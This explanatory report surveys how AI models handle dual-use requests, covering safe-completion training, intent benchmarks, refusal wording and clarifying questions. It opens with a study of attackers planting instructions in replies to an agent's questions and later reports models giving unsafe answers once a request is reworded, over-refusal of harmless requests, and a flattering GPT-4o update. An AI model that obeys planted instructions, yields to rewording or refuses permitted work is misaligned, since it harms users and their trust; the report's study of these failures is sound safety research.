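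Sehwag and colleagues tried two defences on the Gemini models. One scanned incoming messages and removed suspicious parts, which lowered the success rate of attacks through the reply from 35.7% to 27.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 24.3% to 12.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other restricted which tools the agent could use next, which lowered the rate to 23.9% for Flash and 19.3% for Pro. Neither could remove the problem, because the reply contains both the detail the agent needs and the instruction it should ignore, and the attacker often wants the agent to use the same tools the task requires.

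A user who checks only whether the task was done correctly may also miss the damage. Siegel (2026), in *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer*, the company's own summary of the work, considers the worst result to be an agent that completes the user's task correctly and also carries out the attacker's instruction.

The scenarios were simple, with one missing detail and one question. Real conversations have longer replies and more room to hide something, so the researchers expect the true rates to be higher. When a question is this simple, the agent could also restrict the reply, though the researchers did not test this. An agent that needs a date could accept only a date, or offer a few options, and discard any other text. That would be safe for booking a meeting room, but on a sensitive subject a list of options could name a dangerous one.

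## Answering without asking: safe completion and a test of it

An assistant doesn't have to trust what users say about their purpose if its answer would do no harm, whoever received it. OpenAI has trained its models towards such answers since August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and described the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*.

### One request in two wordings

In the paper's main example, a user asks for the electrical details needed to set off a firework charge from a distance. The user may be preparing a Fourth of July display or a school project, or may be building a bomb.

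OpenAI's researchers put this request to o3, an earlier model that the company had trained either to comply or to refuse. They worded it in two ways, both seeking the same information. One version read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered in full, with a list of suitable parts. The other was worded as a request for instructions, and o3 replied only that it couldn't help.

In its written reasoning, o3 treated the first version as a design calculation and the second as instructions for using a weapon. Decisions based on guessed intent are brittle because the guess depends on phrasing, which the user controls. After a refusal, a malicious user can rephrase the request as a homework problem, and an honest user who writes bluntly gets no help.

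The paper calls the second version malicious, although that version doesn't state a harmful aim either. OpenAI's researchers concede that their automatic labels for intent lean towards "malicious". If even they find intent hard to label from one message, that supports their case for relying less on intent.

When given the first version, GPT-5 instead declined to give the figures, explained why, and pointed to fire regulations, the manufacturer's data and certified equipment. It also offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers, or a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. A professional could use those suggestions to get the figures from a supplier. The paper doesn't show GPT-5's reply to the blunter version, so the example can't establish that GPT-5 treats the two alike.

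### How the training works

In the first stage, a reasoning model receives each practice request with the safety policy that covers it, and chooses one of three kinds of reply. It answers harmless requests directly. It gives general guidance without operational detail when the policy restricts a subject but does not ban it. When it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly says why and suggests something else. Another model discards unsafe examples. The model in training then gets the remaining requests and replies without the policy text, so it has to learn to recall the policy.

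The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Graders score each reply from 0 to 1 for safety, with lower scores for more serious violations, and from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. Then

reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, through useful alternatives and a well-explained refusal. These invented scores show how the rule would rank four replies to a dual-use request:

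| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives most of the answer, with a mild violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Gives general guidance and a safe alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Says only "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Because the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, a reply with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. In the sum that Chen and colleagues (2025) use to describe ordinary training, a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh a safety penalty. A flat refusal also gets little reward when the scores are multiplied, so training encourages replies that offer whatever help is safe.

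The second row shows that multiplying the scores lets the model trade a mild violation for a large gain in helpfulness, even though the paper describes the aim as "strictly adhering" to the safety policy. How often this happens depends on how harshly the graders mark mild violations.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to suit the method. The old test was whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for a crime. The new test is whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data or ideas. The inclusion of ideas matters for clarifying questions, because a question that names an option gives the user an idea. If a user asks about car thieves' tactics, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods, but no more.

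The policy still considers intent in one case, when users say plainly that they want to cause harm. The model should then politely decline, even if it would tell anyone else the same general facts. This asymmetry is sensible because hardly anyone has a reason to pretend they want to cause harm, whereas many misusers would lie about having a good purpose.

None of the three kinds of reply is a clarifying question. The graders see the request and the model's final reply, not what the user says next, so a bare question would probably score well for safety and poorly for helpfulness. The reward for safe completion therefore seems likely to discourage models from asking questions on sensitive subjects. Su and Cardie (2026) suspected that training in general has this effect, but the safe-completion paper doesn't report how often its models asked questions.

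### Comparisons with refusal training

The researchers made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in the method of safety training. In the other, they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. The second comparison is closer to what users experienced, but it is weaker evidence about what caused any difference in results, because the two models differ in many ways.

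The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each, graded by another model. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe completion also improved safety on dual-use prompts, with little change elsewhere.

Human reviewers then judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five of them saw each pair of replies, without knowing which model wrote which and without OpenAI's policy to refer to.

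| Model | Replies that reviewers rated safe | Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Small model, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled rows suggest that the method itself made replies slightly safer and much more helpful. That fits OpenAI's aim of stopping models from refusing people they could have helped.

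The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, a grader put 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies in the top two of four levels of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the human test, the share of replies at the lowest safety rating fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. This was one of the larger gains, but it is partly due to the marking scheme. A flat refusal scores 1 by definition and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so some of the rise comes from adding advice to refusals. On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the small model with safe completion was also slightly less safe than its counterpart. The researchers think the extra failures were mild, a pattern that multiplying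 two scores together would tend to produce.

Only the last reply in each conversation was graded, so these results don't show what the models would have said if the user had replied with a reason.

### The approach in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, credited safe completion with significant gains in how the faster version of GPT-5 handled requests for illicit advice. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, uses the term in a section heading, "Safe Completions", and in the name of a measure, the "safe completion rate". In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, the section was called "Disallowed Content" and the measure counted replies that were "not unsafe". Two OpenAI documents from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), keep the new heading.

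A reply counts as a safe completion if OpenAI's policies don't forbid it, so a flat refusal passes, even though the new name suggests that the measure requires more. The separate over-refusal figures show whether a model also helps. The July and September cards together give both figures for seven models on requests about biology, and the table below leaves out the two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6. The two models that appear in both cards have identical scores in each, so the test was probably the same.

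| Model | Safe replies to severe requests | Safe replies to dual-use requests | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

The last two columns show that whenever OpenAI's models became safer on dual-use biology, they also refused more harmless requests, and when they became less safe, they refused fewer. Safe completion was meant to loosen that trade-off, and these figures suggest that it hadn't removed it. The trade-off did shrink, though. GPT-5.4 gained 3.4 points of safety over its predecessor and lost 15.2 points on harmless requests, while Astra gained 5.9 and lost 1.1.

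OpenAI's systems still consider who is asking. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for accounts that show signs of risk. In cybersecurity, that boundary rules out most of the dual-use help available to ordinary users. Astra also follows stricter rules for users it knows or predicts to be under 18, while vetted organisations can get more dual-use help than the public. An account's record, an estimated age or an identity check can change the answer, and all three are harder to fake than a user's claim about fireworks.

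Some of Astra's hardest tests still require a model to consider intent. They are conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals a harmful aim but the whole conversation does.

The training can also fail in a particular version. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that rarely refused on one biosecurity test when OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that screen its replies. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. With all safeguards switched on, every variant refused throughout. Anyone who relies on training alone to make a model's answers safe for everyone should expect an occasional version that gives unsafe ones.

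### When nobody needs to ask about purpose

Suppose a town library keeps a mill owner's letters locked away and gives every visitor the same folder of newspaper cuttings. The librarian doesn't need to ask why a visitor wants the folder. Without that question, visitors get no hint about which purpose to claim, and a visitor who volunteers a false one gets the same cuttings as everyone else.

A question is worth asking only if some reply to it would change the answer. A reply that is easy to fake does so less often than it might seem. In the earlier invented example, 1 asker in 1,000 is a misuser, and a stated good purpose lowers the risk from 0.1% to about 0.095%. Suppose that a full answer is worth 3 units more to an honest user than a safe answer. Without asking, the full answer does more good than harm if a misuser would do less than about 3,000 units of damage with it. After a claim of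 good purpose, that limit rises to about 3,160. If the potential damage falls outside this narrow range, the assistant would give the same answer whatever the user said, so it may as well not ask.

This reasoning applies only to questions about purpose. Safe completion doesn't help an assistant work out which US Open a user means, and an assistant that asks about content can still name a dangerous option. Asking about purpose can still help the assistant choose among safe answers. It can also lead a careless misuser to admit their intent, and under OpenAI's policy the model should then stop helping.

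This approach makes the model less useful to honest specialists. A licensed pyrotechnician who asks GPT-5 for figures gets a referral, and if the model keeps to its rule, no explanation in the chat will change that. Some specialists can solve this problem by getting verified access.

Models don't always keep to the rule. GPT-5's reply about fireworks introduced its suggestions with "If you're working on a permitted, professional display". That names a purpose, much as ChatGPT allegedly did for Adam Raine, but the rest of the reply was suitable for anyone. The phrase does harm only if a user can then get the figures by answering "yes, I am". In CarryOnBench, GPT-5.4 broke the rules more often after users explained themselves, so its answers depended on claims it couldn't check.

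### A test that changes only the intent

OpenAI's tests sampled benign, dual-use and malicious prompts separately, so the malicious ones may have differed from the others in subject or difficulty as well as intent. This makes it hard to tell which difference affected a model's response. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to separate intent from subject and difficulty. It has 115 sets of prompts, each containing a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of a single task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version, for 805 prompts in all.

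The starting topics came from an existing collection of unsafe prompts. GPT-5.4 added topics where some types were scarce and wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the versions in each set differed only in intent. Four computer science students then reviewed the sets. They agreed that nearly all of the dual-use prompts had both an innocent and a harmful reading, and they rated the prompts natural in 92.8% of their judgments.

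Twenty models answered the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each reply for helpfulness and harm. Uppaal and colleagues then multiplied helpfulness by a safety score of 0 or 1, which makes their measure similar to OpenAI's reward but coarser. The average score across all three intents was 0.42 out of 1. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.56, though it may have had an advantage because it wrote the prompts.

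They also counted how often a model stayed safe on all three versions of a task, which an average can hide. Suppose a model gives 30 unsafe replies to 300 prompts, made up of three versions each of 100 tasks. Its average is 90% safe however the failures are distributed. If they fall in ten tasks, the model handles 90% of tasks safely whatever the intent, but if they are spread over 30 tasks, it handles only 70%. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 was safe on all three versions more often.

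Models were safest across whole sets when asked to plan something or give a procedure, and considerably less safe when asked to explain or troubleshoot. They are careful with requests for steps because these look dangerous, but a request to explain why something fails looks like curiosity, even though the explanation may contain what a misuser lacks.

Under Uppaal and colleagues' benchmark, unlike safe completion, a good model gives full help with the benign version of a task and limited help with the dual-use version. But a misuser could lie and send the benign version. If the extra detail in the full answer is dangerous, the model would then give it to the misuser, and if it isn't, the model could have given it to the dual-use user as well. In sets where models stayed safe on both versions, the dual-use reply scored only 0.04 lower, so there was usually little extra to withhold. Those may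 have been the easier sets, however, and in CarryOnBench, where the requests sounded harmful, honest users who didn't explain themselves lost much more help.

### General answers and recast answers

Answering in general terms is a natural compromise when a request is risky. OpenAI's description of safe completion includes "high-level" guidance. Uppaal and colleagues tested whether this works by sorting replies to dual-use prompts into four types. One type, refusal, was very rare. The other three were as follows.

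| Type of reply | Share of replies | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22.01% | 58.14% |
| Concrete answer to a safer task | 54.18% | 18.65% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.60% | 52.06% |

Suppose someone asks how people get past locked doors. A high-level answer would outline the kinds of weakness that doors have without going into detail. A recast answer would give detailed help with a safe, related task, such as choosing a better lock or dealing with being locked out.

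High-level answers did no better than direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues think an answer that omits the steps can still reveal useful mechanisms and weak points. This fits Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard. Under the leakage measure, too, a general remark can raise a reader's belief in the right answer as much as a detailed one can.

The six-point gap between high-level and direct answers is weak evidence that vagueness makes answers less safe. The models chose how to answer, and they may have given high-level answers more often when a prompt was more dangerous, which could explain the gap. Answers were also graded only as safe or unsafe, so the percentages don't show whether the unsafe high-level answers were as harmful as the unsafe direct ones. OpenAI found that the mistakes safe-completion models made were less serious, which could be true even if high-level answers are unsafe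 more often.

The advantage of recast answers is much larger, but some of it may come from how they are defined. A reply counts as recast only if someone judges that it addresses a safer task, and a visibly harmful reply is less likely to qualify. Recasting may also be easiest when there is an obvious, closely related safe task. A fairer test would have the same model answer the same prompt in all three ways. Even so, nearly one in five recast answers was unsafe.

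All three rates may be too low. Uppaal and colleagues compared the machine grader's scores with people's on 120 prompts, using replies from one Llama model. The scores matched closely for benign and malicious prompts, but on dual-use prompts the grader scored harm 0.71 points lower than people did, on a scale from 0 to 3.

### When a change of wording changes the answer

Each dual-use prompt came in five wordings with the same meaning. On average across the models, 53.24% of the prompts got safe replies to all five wordings, 21.39% got unsafe replies to all five, and 25.37% got a mix of the two. The problem in the fireworks example is therefore still common in models much newer than o3.

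This makes it worthwhile for a misuser to keep trying. Judging by the figures for each type of reply, about a third of single replies to dual-use prompts were unsafe. In 46.76% of the groups, at least one of the five wordings got an unsafe reply. So someone whose first reply was safe had roughly a one in five chance of getting an unsafe one by trying the other four wordings.

Some of these changes may be due to chance, because Uppaal and colleagues ran most of the models at their default settings, at which the same prompt can produce different replies. They didn't report how often the outcome would have varied across five tries of an identical prompt. A misuser can exploit chance as easily as wording, but the distinction matters for judging how much a hint about wording helps.

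Two honest users who want the same thing can also get noticeably different help because one of them phrased the request better. Even among the safe replies to a single group, helpfulness scores differed by 0.15 on average between the best and worst wording. The difference was 0.08 for GPT-5.4 and 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why models gave unsafe replies, Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the dual-use prompts it had failed on, without its earlier reply, and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer, so they apparently hadn't recognised the risk. Others, such as GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though they had given the unsafe detail when asked for it directly. The test probably makes models seem better at recognising risk than they are in use, because asking about the right response hints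 at a problem. Still, the result resembles Su and Cardie's finding that models that could flag an unclear question rarely did anything about it.

### From answers to questions

OpenSafeIntent does not score clarifying questions as a type of reply. Its conversations end after one reply, and models wrote the prompts and graded the results. It therefore supports only indirect conclusions about these questions, which a study that scored them directly could overturn.

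The first inference is that a vague question isn't necessarily safe. Suppose the person who asked about locked doors gets the reply, "Do you mean by dealing with the lock, or by going round it?" The question gives no method, but a burglar could learn from it that the lock may not be the only way in. It stays on the original topic in general terms, like the replies that graders found unsafe 58.14% of the time. A question contains less information than an answer, so the unsafe rate for questions should be lower, but nobody has measured it.

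A question can also recast the request as a choice between safe tasks, as in "Are you locked out, or do you want to make your door more secure?" This reveals two purposes the assistant accepts, which would be a serious fault if claiming either one unlocked dangerous detail. Here it is harmless because the assistant would help anybody with either task. A burglar who claims to be locked out learns only how to call a locksmith, who will want proof of address. A developer could check questions before a model asks them by writing the reply that would follow each likely answer and grading those replies too.

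An honest user may want neither of the tasks the assistant offers. A novelist who asked about locked doors, for example, would have to say that neither fits. Adding "or something else?" to the question would leave room for that answer without suggesting what to say.

The second inference is that a clarifying question such as "Is this a physics exercise?" supplies wording as well as a purpose, and the model may be less cautious about requests worded that way. Users nearly always reword their request when they answer a clarifying question, and in about a quarter of the groups, rewording alone changed whether the replies were safe. The benchmark's paraphrases kept the original ambiguity, so they give little evidence of how strongly a push towards innocent wording would affect the replies. The case of o3 and the fireworks suggests that such a push could be enough on its own to change whether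 a reply is safe.

An assistant can lower this risk by asking for more information without suggesting a phrasing, as in "Can you tell me more about what you're trying to do?" This has limited benefit if the user might succeed anyway by rewording the request themselves. Deciding what to withhold before asking, and still withholding it when the user rewords the request, would be more reliable.

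## What developers tell models to say when they decline

When a model withholds something, its reply can leak information in the same ways as a clarifying question. "I can't help with that" shows users that they have reached a limit, and a fuller explanation may show them where the limit lies. OpenAI and Anthropic publish instructions on what their models should say in these replies, and revise them often.

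### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The first version, announced in May 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included "Assume best intentions" and "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its default behaviours. These defaults had to be consistent with the spec's rules, one of which was "Don't provide information hazards". A clarifying question that named a dangerous option would have broken that rule, even though it followed the default of asking.

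By February 2025 OpenAI had changed the default to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A model that states an assumption says how it understood the request, answers on that basis and leaves the user to correct it. This saves the user a step, but it can reveal as much as a question does. For example, a model that says "I'm assuming this is your own account" tells the user a purpose it would accept.

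On 12 September 2025 OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to safe completion. The company expected this to produce "more helpful and transparent model responses around safety boundaries", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The 27 October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), tells models to follow user and developer instructions unless these fall into categories "that require refusal or safe completion". In December the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17. If a model detects a credible risk, it should offer these users safer alternatives and encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult.

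The revision of 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Clarity about limits helps honest users, but on a dangerous subject it could also help a misuser learn what the model will refuse. How much clarity conflicts with safety depends on which limits OpenAI means, since a model can describe what its software can't do without revealing much about its safety rules.

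In March 2026, OpenAI also said that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant had reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", in the offers the model adds to the end of its answers. The company presented this as an improvement in tone, but it should also give the model fewer chances to name an option the user hadn't thought of.

The Spec describes what OpenAI wants, and its models don't always comply. OpenAI makes this distinction in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). On the same day in March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) called the Spec a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* and released tests of how well models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, which the Spec prohibited.

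### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

Anthropic published a constitution of general principles for Claude in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the reply that would work best across all of them. It also warns against assuming bad intent on thin evidence. Claude doesn't always have to give reasons for declining, but it should be open that it is declining, and it shouldn't pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best effort.

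The system prompts for Claude's website and apps contain more specific instructions. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) includes the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April, and its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes the prompt for that model, dated 1 September. The programmer Simon Willison found that Anthropic leaves important parts of these prompts unpublished, so Claude may have instructions that don't appear in either.

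Both prompts discourage clarifying questions. In April Anthropic told Claude that people usually want a reasonable attempt, "not to be interviewed first". Claude was to ask first only when it could not answer without the missing information, such as when the user had forgotten an attachment, and to avoid asking more than one question per reply. The September prompt is shorter and tells Claude to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking about it. It omits the one-question limit, which discouraged compound questions.

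If Claude answers first and then asks what the information is for, the question can't restrict access to what Claude has already shared. That does no harm if the first answer was safe for anyone to read, which is also an aim of safe completion.

In the September prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to treat the user as a capable adult unless it suspects that it is talking to a minor, but makes exceptions for the most dangerous subjects. Claude must not assume "legitimate research intent" when someone asks for technical details about weapons, and must decline however the user frames the request. When it declines to write malicious code, it can explain that the app doesn't permit this even for legitimate purposes. A misuser then gains nothing by claiming a legitimate purpose, but honest security workers have to apply for verified access.

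Anthropic's strictest rules on explaining a refusal are in its child safety guidance. When Claude declines for this reason, it should give "the principle rather than the detection mechanics". It should not reveal which words raised its suspicion, where the line is or what test it applied, because "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it". The rule covers Claude's reasoning as well as its reply. Even while refusing, Claude must not confirm a user's guess about the meaning of coded terms used by people who trade in abuse material, since knowing the current terms helps people gain access to it. The April prompt contains none of this wording.

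Another child-safety rule, present in both versions, bars Claude from adding assumptions that make a request seem safer than the user's own words did. A clarifying question that suggests an innocent reading does much the same thing.

The September prompt applies a similar approach to a harmless subject, copyright. In one example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude replies that this is Sonic, says it can't draw him and makes a skateboarding axolotl instead. Anthropic notes that Claude declines without explaining what made the character recognisable. Claude does confirm who the hedgehog is, which is harmless here but would be a mistake if the user had used a coded term.

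In a second example, a user asks for a copy of a famous picture-book cover. Claude declines, offers an original cover or a discussion of the design, and asks what title the user would like. This question is safe because Claude would make an original cover for any title.

Under the September prompt, Claude should give information about illegal drugs that could save a life, such as the signs of an overdose, but no instructions on doses. It can refer people to established harm-reduction websites for more. Willison notes that this paragraph of the prompt is new. The referral points people towards information that Claude withholds, presumably on the judgement that they are better off reading it alongside warnings than finding it elsewhere.

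In both prompts, Anthropic also tells Claude not to name methods to someone who is thinking about suicide, even when telling them what to remove from their home. In April, Anthropic also told Claude to avoid "safety assessment questions" when it suspected a mental health crisis, and to express concern directly instead. The September prompt doesn't include that instruction. The studies of suicide screening described earlier found no sign that asking about suicide plants the idea, so dropping the instruction seems sensible, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for doing so.

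Finally, both prompts tell Claude that shorter replies are safer when a conversation feels risky. A short reply is less likely to leak something, but a sudden change in length is a hint that the last message touched on something important. Claude could weaken that hint by also being brief on related subjects that carry no risk, but it would then be less useful on those subjects.

### What a reason gives away

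An honest user who gets a refusal needs to know whether the model has misunderstood. *Refuse without Refusal* gives the example of someone who asks, "Where can I shoot a good photo?" If a model reacts to the word "shoot" and says only that it can't help, the photographer may not see why. The mistake is obvious and easy to correct if the model says that it can't help with shooting people. Someone who did want to shoot people would learn nothing new from this reason, because they already knew what they had asked for.

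Giving a more specific reason is riskier. Suppose a request contains 16 details and the model refused because of one of them. If the reply identifies that detail, a misuser knows exactly what to change. But a misuser who gets no reason can leave out half of the details, see whether the model answers, and keep halving the group that contains the problem. Withholding the specific reason therefore delays the misuser by about four messages, since 2⁴ is 16, or more if the model reacts inconsistently to changes of wording.

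An honest user would need the same four attempts and is probably more likely to give up. So on most subjects, a rule against giving specific reasons does little to stop determined people and can frustrate other users. The rule makes more sense where the stakes are very high or where the service detects repeated attempts.

A refusal that gives only the subject as its reason is often enough for an honest user, and it is close to what Anthropic means by stating the principle. It doesn't help someone whose request was refused over a detail. For example, a pest controller who is told "I can't help with poisons" won't learn that the quantity was the problem.

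Giving reasons may also make models better at deciding when to refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* splits the refusals in a training set into the stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that") and the explanation that follows. Models trained on the explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe. The stock sentence had encouraged models to react to alarming words instead of meaning. The models trained on explanations also resisted jailbreaks about as well, but unless the attacks adapted to the explanations, that result doesn't show how much an attacker could learn from them.

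The table compares several replies to a visitor who has asked the town library for the mill owner's private letters. Only the owner's family may see the letters, and the visitor doesn't know whether any survive.

| The librarian's reply | Naming an option | Confirming a guess | Naming the accepted purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | No | Yes, if the librarian says this only about papers that exist | No |
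| "Those letters are private." | No | Yes | No |
| "Only the family may see them." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I can show you the newspaper cuttings." | Yes, but a safe one | Perhaps, if the visitor notices what is missing | No |
| "What would you like to find out?" | No | Only if the librarian asks some visitors and not others | No |
| "Are you a member of the family?" | No | Partly | Yes |

The bare refusal is better than the specific reason in the third row, but it still confirms a guess and gives an honest visitor nothing. Offering the cuttings helps an honest visitor and doesn't depend on who is asking. The open question reveals the least, but if the visitor asks for the letters again, the librarian will have to choose one of the other replies.

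As with verified access, naming the accepted purpose does little harm if the librarian checks identity. A relative who hears "Only the family may see them" then knows what proof to bring.

### Which refusals people prefer

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to different ways of declining. Each of the 480 participants used four chatbots and judged two replies from each, for 3,840 query-response pairs. The requests covered offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy.

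Before seeing each reply, participants read a neutral-sounding request and a motive for making it. For example, one request was for some classic jokes. The innocent motive was to collect them for a light-hearted book, and the malicious one was to rework them to offend particular groups. Every participant had both kinds of motive. GPT-4o had written five replies to each request:

- a direct refusal,
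- a refusal with an explanation,
- a redirection, which declines openly and offers something related,
- *partial compliance*, which gives general information without usable details and doesn't mention that anything is missing, and
- full compliance.

Participants liked full compliance best, whichever motive they were assigned. Of the other four kinds of reply, they preferred partial compliance, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a direct refusal. Their reactions depended most on how well the reply matched their expectations, and hardly at all on their assigned motive. The result about expectations is less informative than it sounds, because participants rated the match themselves, and someone annoyed by a reply may rate it lower on every scale.

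Participants who pretended to have a bad motive disliked refusals about as much as those who pretended to have a good one. Real misusers may react differently, and developers have no reason to please them anyway. But the wording of a refusal has a large effect on how honest users feel about it.

The advantage of partial compliance over the other refusals is that it hides the limit, so a misuser gets less confirmation of having found something sensitive. But an honest user can't tell that anything is missing either, so they don't know to explain their purpose or look elsewhere. Vagueness is also an unreliable safeguard, as Uppaal and colleagues found with high-level answers.

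Partial compliance also conflicts with both companies' rules. Anthropic tells Claude not to disguise a weakened answer, and OpenAI wants its models to be transparent about safety boundaries. A model could keep the general information and add that it has left out some details. Users might then like the answer less, since participants preferred partial compliance to redirection, which is open about declining.

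In further tests, Zheng, Hu and colleagues found that nine leading models of the time rarely used partial compliance and mostly gave direct or explained refusals. Six reward models, which score replies during training, also scored partial compliance too low. The study did not include clarifying questions among its five types of reply, so it doesn't show whether people would rather answer a question than be refused, but the small survey by Tang and colleagues suggests that some would.

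### Telling a model to ask

Developers who want more clarifying questions can ask for them in the system prompt. In a November 2026 study, Gupta and Tanwisuth compared this instruction with others across 13 models. They wrote eight families of system prompt, each telling the model to prioritise one thing: answering, refusing, clarifying, relying on evidence, obeying higher-ranking instructions, ignoring instructions inside quoted text, giving safe help, or treating harmful text as material to analyse. Each family had three levels of detail, with three wordings at each level, for a total of 72 prompts.

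A prompt can make a model refuse more harmful requests either by helping it distinguish them from harmless ones or by making it more likely to refuse any request. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated these effects with two measures from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer tells a signal from noise. *Discriminability*, written d′, measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The *response criterion*, c, measures the model's overall bias against refusing.

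d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

c = −½ × [z(share of harmful requests refused) + z(share of harmless requests refused)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, its d′ is 2 and its c is 0. Suppose a stricter prompt raises those rates to 93% and 31%, which correspond to about 1.5 and −0.5. The d′ is still 2, so the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But c has fallen to −0.5, because the model now refuses more harmful requests and nearly twice as many harmless ones.

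In the experiment, prompts mostly changed how ready models were to refuse. The average criterion, which is lower when a model is readier to refuse, was 0.302 with prompts to refuse and 0.553 with prompts to answer, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. Discriminability (d′) changed much less. It was 2.46 with prompts to answer, 2.28 with prompts to clarify and 2.25 with prompts to rely on evidence. More detailed prompts also made models readier to refuse but had no clear effect on d′. The choice of model affected d′ far more than the choice of prompt did.

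If the averages are taken at face value, prompts to clarify made models slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The averages for prompts to answer correspond to a model that refuses about 75% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones. The d′ of 2.28 for prompts to clarify corresponds to refusing about 69% of harmful requests, if the model still refuses 4% of harmless ones.

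But the scoring could explain the whole difference. Only a refusal counted as detecting a harmful request, so a clarifying question counted as a miss, the same as a full answer. If a model responded with a clarifying question to six in every hundred harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused, its d′ would fall from 2.46 to 2.28. That would happen even if the model had detected the danger in all six and would have refused after the user replied.

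The evidence about the best models is limited. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave each of the ten open-weight models 850 requests, but to save money they gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 each. Only eight of the 28 requests given to every model were harmful, so a different response to one of them would change a model's refusal rate for harmful requests by 12.5 percentage points. The main result holds without these three models, since the choice of prompt still affected the other ten models' readiness to refuse much more than their discriminability.

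Prompts to clarify led models to ask more clarifying questions, and the count of these questions looks fairly reliable. When a human rater checked the automatic labels, they matched on 14 of the 15 replies that the rater considered clarifying questions. They matched on only 5 of the 27 that the rater considered safe help, which accounts for most of the disagreement. But the published totals don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so they don't show whether models asked when a question was needed.

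The nine prompts to clarify also don't specify what a question may contain. Some include an instruction to ask one "concise" or "targeted" question. That keeps the conversation short, but a targeted question is more likely than an open one to name an option or a purpose.

### How benchmarks score a question

Developers tend to train models to score well on benchmarks, so it matters how benchmarks treat clarifying questions, and this varies widely. XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, has labels for full refusal, partial refusal and compliance, and a clarifying question fits none of them well. The table shows how benchmarks would treat a question that named a dangerous option in reply to an ambiguous or harmful request.

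| Test | Likely score |
|---|---|
| XSTest | No label of its own |
| Gupta and Tanwisuth, types of reply | Clarification |
| Gupta and Tanwisuth, d′ | A miss, if the request was harmful |
| *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, over-refusal | Appropriate, unless it includes something like operational instructions |
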